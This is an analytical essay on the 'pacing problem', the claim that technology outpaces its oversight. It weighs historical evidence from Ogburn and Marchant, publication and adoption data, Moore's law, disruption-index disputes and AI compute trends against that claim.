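# Why technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it, from early modern science to AI

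## The claim that technology changes faster than its oversight

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to oversee it. Sociologists, engineers and lawyers have made versions of the claim for about a century, first about factory machinery, then about computers, nanotechnology and genetic testing, and now usually about artificial intelligence (AI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, adds that even AI developers are very unsure what risks and uses are coming.

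Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. The time between major changes has shrunk, from centuries in science to decades in technology to years or months in AI.
2. The time institutions need to respond has not shrunk to match.
3. So more change now happens before a rule takes effect.
4. So governments must prepare oversight in advance.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 is a claim about history, which can be checked against counts of journals, discoveries and patents since the seventeenth century, the dates at which countries adopted successive technologies, and, for AI, results on comparable tests over several years. Premise 2 depends on how long lawmaking takes, and whether it takes more or less time than it did fifty years ago. Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 mostly by arithmetic, but anyone can also check it directly by taking a law, such as the European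 Union's AI Act, and listing what changed between its first draft and the day it applied. Premise 4 is a recommendation, which depends on how much harm a delay does, what happened while earlier technologies waited for rules, how much existing law already covers, and whether rules written early have worked.

Some critics reject one of the first three premises. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, called the lag of regulation "an old argument and not universally true". Others could accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject premise 4. If rules arrive late, a government could slow the technology, speed up its own procedures, rely on general laws that already forbid the harm, or accept the delay where the harm is small and reversible. Preparation is the better choice only if those options are worse or insufficient. Preparation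 also faces the Collingridge dilemma, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises. Intervention is possible early on, when a technology's effects are uncertain, but change is difficult once the effects are clear.

### Four measures of time

Writers on this subject use "lag" for several different intervals, which causes a good deal of disagreement. Four measures are enough for most purposes.

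Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A database with 1,000 records in 2000, 2,000 in 2003 and 4,000 in 2006 has a doubling time of three years. If a quantity grows exponentially from A to B in t years, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(B/A), and it stays constant while the growth stays exponential.

For the other three, suppose an engineer invents a medical device in 1990. In 1998, hospitals in one country become the first to use it. In 2005 a journal publishes the first evidence that it injures patients, and in 2011 a law on such devices takes effect.

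| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption lag | The technology's invention | Its use in a given country or group | 1990 to 1998: 8 years |
| Governance lag | The technology's first practical use | The first binding rule made for it | 1998 to 2011: 13 years |
| Response time | The first public evidence of a problem | A binding rule in force against it | 2005 to 2011: 6 years |

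A governance lag of 13 years may not reflect negligence, because for seven of those years nobody had public evidence of an injury. Response time, which is counted from when evidence appears, is a fairer measure of how quickly a government acts, but it makes a country that collects no injury reports look quick. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, raises a similar concern about robots: a sector may respond promptly to the deployments it can see while its reporting covers only a small share of them. Liu uses "governance lag" more broadly than the table does, to include a mismatch in capability as well as a delay. Under Liu's definition, a formal regulatory review or a funded support programme can end the lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations cannot.

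### A high speed, a rising speed and a widening gap

People who complain that the law cannot keep up with technology may mean three different things: that technology changes fast, that it is changing faster than before, or that the law is falling further behind. If r major changes happen each year and a rule takes L years to make, then r × L changes happen before the rule takes effect.

If a technology goes through one major change every two years and a rule takes eight years to make, four changes happen before the rule applies. If neither number changes, the count will still be four in thirty years. If the technology starts changing every year, the count rises to eight, unless lawmakers also cut their procedure to four years, which keeps it at four. Faster technological change therefore does not necessarily widen the gap. The gap can also widen when technology does not speed up. If changes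 still come every two years but the procedure stretches to twelve, six changes happen before the rule applies.

Premise 3 is a claim about r × L. Evidence that technology is fast does not support it, and evidence that technology is speeding up supports it only partly, because L still has to be examined.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a larger amount each year but by the same percentage. Whether its growth counts as accelerating or merely fast depends on what a regulator has to cope with. An inspector who must examine every new product cares about the number added each year, while someone setting a threshold may care more about the factor by which the quantity will outgrow it.

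### Ogburn and the factory accidents

The American sociologist William Ogburn described the idea systematically in an early account in 1922, calling it "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, meaning houses, machines and factories, from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture usually changes first. The lag is the period when old laws remain in place under conditions they no longer fit.

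His test case was industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked on farms and with hand tools, accidents at work were few, and courts handled them under the common law of negligence by making the person at fault pay. Factory machinery injured far more people. Meanwhile, from about 1840, courts let employers avoid payment by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's carelessness. Even after New York amended these rules, insurers there paid on only about one reported injury in eight. Workers' compensation replaced the lawsuit with a payment fixed according to the injury. Apart from a few narrow or short-lived schemes, no state had such a law in force before 1910. By January 1922, 42 of the 48 states did.

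Ogburn put the lag in workers' compensation laws at about half a century, since the need arose between 1850 and 1870 and the laws came around 1915. He estimated that 300,000 male industrial workers died between 1870 and 1910, by applying to those years a rate of one death per thousand workers a year, calculated from 1913 figures. Compensation laws would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they would have supported the families, and Ogburn thought they would have pushed employers into safety campaigns decades sooner.

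The end of this lag is easy to date, but Ogburn had no early accident statistics from which to date its beginning. He instead used coal output, railway mileage and employment to infer when the need for a new law arose, and judged that the law should have changed by then. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, recounts that critics attacked the concept as subjective, but that it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. In 1959 the sociologist C. Wright Mills made much the same complaint, that a judgment about what ought to have happened was being presented as a statement about dates.

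Ogburn himself notes that Germany had workers' compensation in 1884. American legislators had a working model to copy for some thirty years, so neither the speed of machinery nor a shortage of ideas explains their delay. Ogburn's explanations included legislatures that met every two years and the need for representatives of every class to vote for a change that only one class felt it needed. This is decent support for premise 2, that institutions are slow, but it doesn't support premise 1, since the fifty-year lag would have occurred even if technology had not been accelerating.

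He did expect material culture to change ever faster, because inventions build on earlier inventions, and he expected the lags to accumulate. This is essentially premise 3. He also considered adjusting the law before the machinery arrived, and thought it conceivable, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

### Wiener, von Neumann and the speed of people

By the 1950s, the argument included an explanation for why oversight stays slow. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, 1955), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors fix most time scales. Faster industry had therefore done more to extend processes over larger areas of the earth than to shorten the time they took. He expected progress to keep accelerating and the earth to run out of room to absorb it.

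So von Neumann accepted that the speed was rising and that humans had a limit, but he did not reach premise 4. In his closing passage, reprinted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, the only safeguard he could find was a long series of small, correct decisions, made day to day or perhaps year to year. If nobody can foresee a problem, nobody can prepare for it in detail. The disagreement between this view and premise 4 continues today.

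Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was concerned with much shorter intervals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But he worried that the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. In one of his examples of the danger, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He can go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has a working off switch, but the owner doesn't know when to use it, and Wiener insisted that control requires both the switch and that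 information.

Wiener's remedy was to act beforehand. If a machine works too fast for anyone to intervene partway, its makers should first be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. This is premise 4 as a rule for engineers. It is less clearly a rule for legislatures, though people now read it that way. Wiener held that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster, and he described science as the *slow* partner, a process in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. He explains why human control may fail to speed up, but he did not argue that lawmaking falls behind science.

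### Marchant and the slowing of law

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) has the subtitle "the pacing problem". The law professor Gary Marchant makes the legal case in a chapter of the book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011). He begins with signs of acceleration, many of them doubling times. The number of scientific journals, for instance, doubled about every 15 years over 250 years. Scientific citations on nanotechnology rose from about 400 in 1990 to more than 10,000 in 2002, doubling every 2.4 years.

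These figures are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they seem. A doubling time that stays at 15 years for two and a half centuries means the percentage growth rate was steady, and a young field like nanotechnology grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing. The patent figures come closer to supporting the premise, since applications grew by 1.99% a year between 1883 and 1959 and by 7% between 2004 and 2005. But comparing a single year with a 76-year average is still weak evidence.

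Marchant distinguishes two legal problems. One is that legislators write laws as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied the duties of states with polluted air to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. This happened without any exotic technology, because Congress had not allowed for the standard to change.

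The other problem, which Marchant adds to Ogburn and Wiener's accounts, is that legal institutions may be getting slower. In the terms used above, L may be rising as well as r. Legislatures act rarely, often after a disaster, and then leave a statute alone for years or decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend a rule in court, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and appeals take years. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, the judges noted that the conduct they were ruling on was six years old, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

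Most of this shows that law is slow, but not that it is getting slower. Courts, for example, have always followed precedent. Marchant describes a trend only for the agencies, and he notes that scholars dispute how far ossification goes and what causes it. The chapter also quotes many experts who say that regulation trails nanotechnology, genetics or the internet. This is good evidence of what experts believed around 2010, but the chapter never compares response times at two dates, which it would need to do to show that the gap is growing.

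Marchant qualifies the thesis. He writes that law has a proper role as a brake and that early rules can lock in an inferior technology, and he thought regulating nanotechnology then would probably be premature. Law can also act before the science is ready, as in the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, when juries had to decide whether the implants were safe before researchers had adequate data. His conclusion is also milder than premise 4. He argues that the law must adapt better because societies are unlikely to slow science, and several of his nine suggestions, such as faster rulemaking and specialised courts, would help the law respond sooner rather than prepare in advance.

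MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the full four-step argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In that decade, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Because people do not think or learn ten times faster to match, it is as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration and conclude that preparation should start now. Their premise 1 is a forecast about what AI will do to research, whereas Ogburn's and Marchant's were interpretations of the past. They expect research to speed up more in mathematics and computing than in fields that depend on slow experiments.

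Their premise 2 has two parts that should be considered separately. One is the speed of human brains, which nobody knows how to change. The other is the schedules institutions follow, and their example is the approval of a Covid vaccine in the United States. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that a legislature can shorten.

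## How fast science and technology have changed since 1600

Premise 1 is that the time between major changes has shrunk. Nobody can count the major changes since 1600, because people disagree about which were major. Historians and economists therefore measure other things, such as the number of scientific papers, the years before a country adopts an invention, the number of transistors on a chip, or output per hour of work. The answer depends a good deal on which measure they choose.

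### Three centuries of scientific papers

Derek de Solla Price, the historian who founded the quantitative study of science, gave the same 15-year doubling time for journals as Marchant's chapter. He reported in 1961 that the number of journals grew tenfold every half-century at that rate, according to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for both papers and scientists, from Newton's lifetime almost to Price's own. Over those nearly 300 years, science grew about a million times larger.

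Price thought that existing papers lead to new ones. By his estimate, an average paper is cited once a year, and it takes about 12 citations to produce a new paper. Every 12 existing papers therefore lead to about one new paper a year, a growth rate of about 8%.

Steady growth of this kind can feel like acceleration to the people living through it. Price's best-known remark, from *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists in history are alive now. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after entering the profession. Three doublings fit into those 45 years, so seven-eighths of all scientists in history are still alive. A constant doubling time gives the same answer for 1800 as for 1960, so the remark is not evidence that the doubling time has shrunk.

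Price worked from lists of journals and specialist bibliographies. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, used four large databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions, which goes back to 1665. They fitted exponential curves to the cumulative number of publications in each year up to 2018, and estimated from the data when the growth rate changed. With a single rate for the whole period, growth was 4.10% a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years. Models that divided the period into segments with different rates fitted much better. The best model had five segments, but it was only slightly better than one with four, and Bornmann and colleagues describe four historical phases.

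| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

On these figures, the growth of science sped up in the early nineteenth century, slowed during the depressions and world wars, and then recovered. The post-war rate is slightly below the rate for 1815 to 1881. Doubling times show no trend towards getting shorter over the last two hundred years, although growth did speed up within the twentieth century. The earliest figures are the least certain, because three of the four databases don't cover the years before 1800 and Bornmann and colleagues had to estimate the missing values.

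Price expected shortages of money and people to limit the growth. He thought that the richest countries had begun to fall behind their old growth rate around 1950 and would be in serious trouble within 30 to 45 years, while developing countries kept the world total growing. The world total did keep growing, and Bornmann and colleagues found that plain exponential growth fitted better than an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

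### Why more papers need not mean more discoveries

A count of papers gives the discovery of DNA's structure the same weight as a minor correction. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951), Price observed that sudden outstanding advances by individual researchers had no significant effect on the growth curve. The curve is therefore a reasonable measure of the amount of scientific activity, but if great discoveries don't affect it, it can't show whether they are becoming more frequent.

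The same study found that the literature of one small field, the mathematics of determinants and matrices, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew by roughly the same number of papers each year. Price suspected that the research front had moved on, and that a field left behind it no longer attracts a growing number of researchers. The total literature can therefore grow exponentially while many of the fields within it grow much more slowly.

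Most of the increase seems to come from growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen. Researchers can also divide one result among several papers, which raises the count without adding knowledge.

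Price conjectured that the real stature of a field grows with the logarithm of its size, because an author finds it about as hard to go from 100 papers to 200 as from one to two. Each doubling in size would then add the same amount of stature, so a field with a constant doubling time would progress steadily, without accelerating. He also estimated that, of a million publishing scientists, about a thousand would write half of the papers and perhaps 70 to 80% of the important ones. These were guesses, and Price presented the logarithm only as an analogy with experimental psychology. But inferring faster discovery from the growth in publications is also a guess, because it assumes that the average paper has kept its value.

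The volume of scientific literature still matters to regulators. If an agency has to review everything known about a chemical, and the literature on it grows at the overall rate, the amount it has to read doubles every 14 years. This growth is not evidence that scientific revolutions are becoming more frequent.

### How long countries take to adopt an invention

The best historical evidence for premise 1 comes from adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

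Few countries recorded when somebody first used a telephone or a steamship, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer the dates. When a country takes up a technology, its use climbs steeply at first and then more gradually, so a country where use was still climbing steeply in 1950 probably started later than one where the curve had already flattened. Comin and Hobijn estimated the general shape of the curve from American data and applied it to the other countries, after allowing for differences in income. For steam- and motor-powered merchant ships, they estimated starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

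The 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which has a slightly higher average lag of 47 years, found that the lag shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before digital technology. One weakness of the method is that it dated adoption more than ten years before invention for 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs, nearly a third, and Comin and Hobijn left those pairs out.

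Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) updated the exercise for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their average lag is 41 years. Some of their estimates fit the claim that lags have shortened, and others don't.

| Technology | Date they use for its invention | Average adoption lag |
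| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar panels took longer to spread than the telephone did. Digital technologies spread quickly because many of them could run on equipment people already had, whereas a new energy source has to compete with power stations that are already running. Adoption times have shortened across inventions as a group, but a regulator can't assume that the next invention will follow the trend.

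Two features of the data also exaggerate the trend. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before it was cheap enough for most uses, but they date 4G from a commercial service in Norway. If they had dated 4G from its first laboratory work, its lag would be longer. Their figures also stop in 2023, so no country could have shown a lag of more than 14 years for a 2009 technology. They found that lags fell by 0.92% for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% after 1990, but the second figure is weak evidence for a new acceleration because their post-1990 technologies are three successive generations of mobile network.

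Missing late adopters can't account for most of the difference between computers and steamships, because nearly every country had some personal computers and internet connections by the early 2000s. But widespread use may come much later than first use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

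When a technology spreads between countries faster, governments have less time to learn from the countries that adopted it first. A country that built railways half a century after Britain could study British accidents before it wrote its own rules, but one that gets a technology two years after the pioneer has little experience to draw on.

### Moore's law and what it cost to maintain

In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of about 33 million in 50 years.

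Moore's law, which people often cite as proof that technology is accelerating, is better evidence that one technology improved extremely fast for a long time. The doubling time for components on a chip rose from one year to two, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive put it closer to two and a half. Percentage growth has therefore slowed since 1965, although the number of components added each year kept rising.

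Even this steady pace took a rapidly growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate into two factors, the number of effective researchers and the productivity of each:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Chip density kept growing at a roughly constant rate, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its former level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting an earlier version of the work by Bloom and colleagues, gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. They found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

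Bloom and colleagues show that the pace of progress has depended on an ever larger research workforce. This doesn't prove that technology is slowing, though critics of the acceleration story sometimes cite it as proof. A regulator facing new chips every two years has the same problem whether a thousand engineers designed them or eighteen thousand did. Progress would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing and their productivity kept falling. But if something greatly increased the effective number of researchers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to do, progress could speed up even while ideas kept getting harder to find.

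### Brooks on the decades between an idea and its use

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that people misjudge the speed of technology because they confuse several different processes. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush often follows, with improvements on essentially the same idea arriving about every six months. Publicity follows a much faster cycle. Deployment at scale typically takes another twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years of such deployment.

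Brooks dates computational models of neurons from 1943 and the ancestor of today's artificial neurons from 1960. Neural networks overtook other methods of labelling images only in 2012, and large language models followed roughly a decade later. His example for hardware is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about one that had driven on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the cars Waymo now operates. Waymo has since become the leader in the United States, but its fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone.

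Brooks was too quick to dismiss a reader's suggestion that these cycles were getting shorter as the mistake of thinking "this time is different". Comin and Hobijn found shorter lags across a whole set of technologies, while Brooks picked his cases himself. Chatbots built on large language models also reached mass use within about three years of their release. That is hard to reconcile with software taking twenty years to reach full deployment, unless full deployment means that firms have reorganised their work around it.

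This conflict is smaller than it seems, because an adoption lag covers only the middle of the process Brooks describes, which runs from early research to a changed economy. That middle could shrink from fifty years to five while the whole process still took a lifetime. His account is also somewhat reassuring about premise 4. If a technology spends decades in laboratories, a government can see it coming for a long time, although it may not know which of the many ideas there will work. But a government that waits for the demonstration before preparing will start just as the six-month improvements begin.

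### Adams, Kurzweil and lists of milestones

The American historian Henry Adams looked beyond the spread of inventions and proposed a "law of acceleration" for history as a whole in *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907. One of his measures was the world's coal power, which he thought had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, again a constant doubling time.

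In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Henry Adams claimed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. The electric phase would then last about 17 years and the next phase about four, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. He calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit around 2025.

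Adams's formula fails even before anyone compares it with events, because its prediction depends on the unit of time, which can't be true of a law of history. If he counts in years, the square root of 300 is about 17, or 17 years. If he counts in months, the same period is 3,600 months, and the square root is 60 months, or five years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known modern version of the claim that progress is accelerating in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the old rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years' worth. This figure depends on the rate doubling each decade, and there is no generally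 accepted unit for measuring progress.

Kurzweil's broadest evidence comes from 15 lists of milestones in biological evolution and human history. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which means the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

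The choice of milestones can produce that line even if change isn't accelerating. Suppose an author picks one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gap after each milestone is 90% of the milestone's age, so the plot is a straight line. An author in 1600 who chose milestones the same way would have drawn the same line, with the gaps vanishing in 1600. The writer Kevin Kelly made essentially this objection in 2006 when he argued that Kurzweil's "singularity", a point at which change becomes too fast to follow, would seem near from any date.

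People do tend to select events this way, remembering recent inventions in detail and merging old ones into large categories. Most timelines have one entry for "agriculture", which covers thousands of years of separate inventions in breeding, irrigation and storage, but separate entries for the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. Kurzweil's use of 15 lists by different authors protects against the quirks of any one author, but it does little to remove this shared bias, because nearly all of them were looking back from the late twentieth century.

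The objection has limits. Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) dates the first stone tools to 3.4 million years ago and the control of fire to 2.4 million years later. Forgotten inventions can't explain a gap that long, since nobody thinks they included anything comparable to railways or antibiotics. Technology has clearly changed faster since 1800 than it did in prehistory.

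This doesn't settle whether technology is changing faster now than in 1900, which is the comparison that matters for laws and agencies. In Roser's example, flight went from the Wright brothers' first aeroplane in 1903 to the Moon landing in 1969, 66 years later. The next 66 years would end in 2035, and airliners still fly at about the speed they reached in the 1960s. To test fairly for acceleration, a historian would have to define what counts as a milestone before looking at any dates, or compare lists of milestones written in 1900, 1950 and 2000 and correct for how long ago each event was.

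### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study that seemed to point the other way. Using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, they reported that new work had become much less likely to break with what came before. Their measure was the CD index, short for "consolidation-disruption". For any paper, take the later papers from the next five years and count three groups:

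- F, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- B, those that cite the paper and at least one of its references
- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, the paper scores 0.25. A score of 1 means that nobody who builds on the paper cites its predecessors, and −1 means that everybody does. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences.

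In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score from the original charts, although they were still in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such errors were more common in older records, which made past work look more disruptive than it was. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents.

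*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, with a reply. The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), said that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

In a longer answer, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) ran the critics' statistical model on the original data and still found a decline of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. They also criticized SciSciNet, the free database on which the critics had partly relied. About a fifth of the works they could check in it were non-research items: editorials, obituaries, reviews and books, including the Dr. Seuss stories, which naturally cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the original study's main source, and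 45 of those had proper references there.

This reply makes it unlikely that bad records explain the whole decline, but the remaining decline is far smaller than the raw falls of 0.36 or more in the original averages. Park and colleagues call it large because it is about the same size as the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and one that won a Nobel Prize, at 0.131. That comparison also shows a weakness in the index, since Nobel-winning papers score only slightly above ordinary ones on a scale that runs up to 1.

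Other critics doubt the measure for different reasons. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that citation inflation distorts the index. As the literature grows and reference lists get longer, later papers become more likely to cite a given paper's references, which lowers that paper's score even if science hasn't changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether. Park and colleagues answer that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some using the text of papers or economic data instead of citations.

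The result for patents has its own problem because the original data began in 1976. A patent from 1980 appeared to have few predecessors only because the older ones were missing. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) added the older patents and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. With this correction, the average disruption score for 1980 drops from 0.39 to 0.09, and by 2005 it has fallen only to 0.04, according to heise online's *Measurement error*.

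Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant over the decades while the total number of works grew enormously, so breakthroughs became a smaller share of the literature. For premise 1, this finding matters more than the disputed average. Even if they are right about the average, their study gives no reason to think that a government in 2010 faced either fewer or more breakthroughs per year than one in 1950.

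### Gordon on the slowdown in American growth

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon examines how technology affects output. He calculates that output per hour of work in the United States grew by 1.79% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and only 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in 43 years at the 1970–2014 rate.

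Gordon argues that a few great inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed almost every part of life within about a century. In his view, such changes could happen only once, as when a household got its first electric light or indoor toilet. He thinks computers changed communication and entertainment a great deal, but food, clothing, housing and transport much less.

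Output per hour is a flawed measure of how fast technology changes. It misses much of the value of free services, reflects education and investment as well as invention, and can lag decades behind an invention, as Brooks would expect. A technology can also need rules without raising productivity much, as social media did. Still, if the pace of change had been rising steadily across the whole economy, some sign of it should appear in output per hour. Its absence from Gordon's figures is strong evidence against the idea that each generation in a rich country has lived through more material change than the one before. The figures end in 2014, before AI did much research or office work, so they are weak evidence about the years since.

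### Which versions of the compression claim survive

The slogan that change has gone from centuries to decades to months is persuasive in large part because it measures something different each time. The centuries are usually the time between scientific revolutions, the decades are the time from an invention to its widespread use, and the months are the time between one AI model and the next. Improvements to the steam engine might also have been months apart if counted the way people now count AI models. When the measure stays the same, the intervals have shortened in some cases but not in others.

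The claim that science and technology change faster than they used to is best supported for adoption. The time between an invention and its first use in a typical country has fallen from about a century for steamships to roughly 15 years or less for computers and the internet, even if the most recent figures overstate the trend and energy technologies don't follow it. A weaker claim about the volume of research also holds. Scientists publish far more each year than they did a century ago, and agencies that have to read the results have more work.

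There is much less support for the claim that major discoveries come at ever shorter intervals. Publication counts can't show whether it is true, lists of milestones would suggest it even if it were false, and the number of highly disruptive papers, which is weak evidence, has stayed flat. The claim that growth rates keep rising has even less support. Scientific publishing grew slightly faster in the mid-nineteenth century than it has since 1952, chip density now takes longer to double than it did in 1965, and American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970.

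Whether r has risen in r × L therefore depends on what a government counts as a change. The number of new products and findings that an agency must examine has almost certainly risen, but there is no good evidence that upheavals on the scale of electricity became more frequent during the twentieth century. Before AI, a widening gap between technology and law would therefore have had to come mostly from a heavier workload, the faster spread of inventions across borders, or slower lawmaking.

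## How fast AI has changed and how its speed is measured

For most of its history, AI changed slowly. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers hoped that ten researchers could make significant progress towards thinking machines in two months. Early programs proved theorems and played checkers, and in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. By the early 1970s, funders had lost patience. The mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the British government and the American military's research agency cut their funding.

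Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied long lists of rules drawn from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second funding slump lasted into the 1990s.

AI's recent rapid progress dates from 2012, when a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest in labelling photographs. It was allowed five guesses per picture and missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Developers then found that such networks kept improving with more data and computing power, so they used much more of both. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the computing power used to train notable systems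 doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

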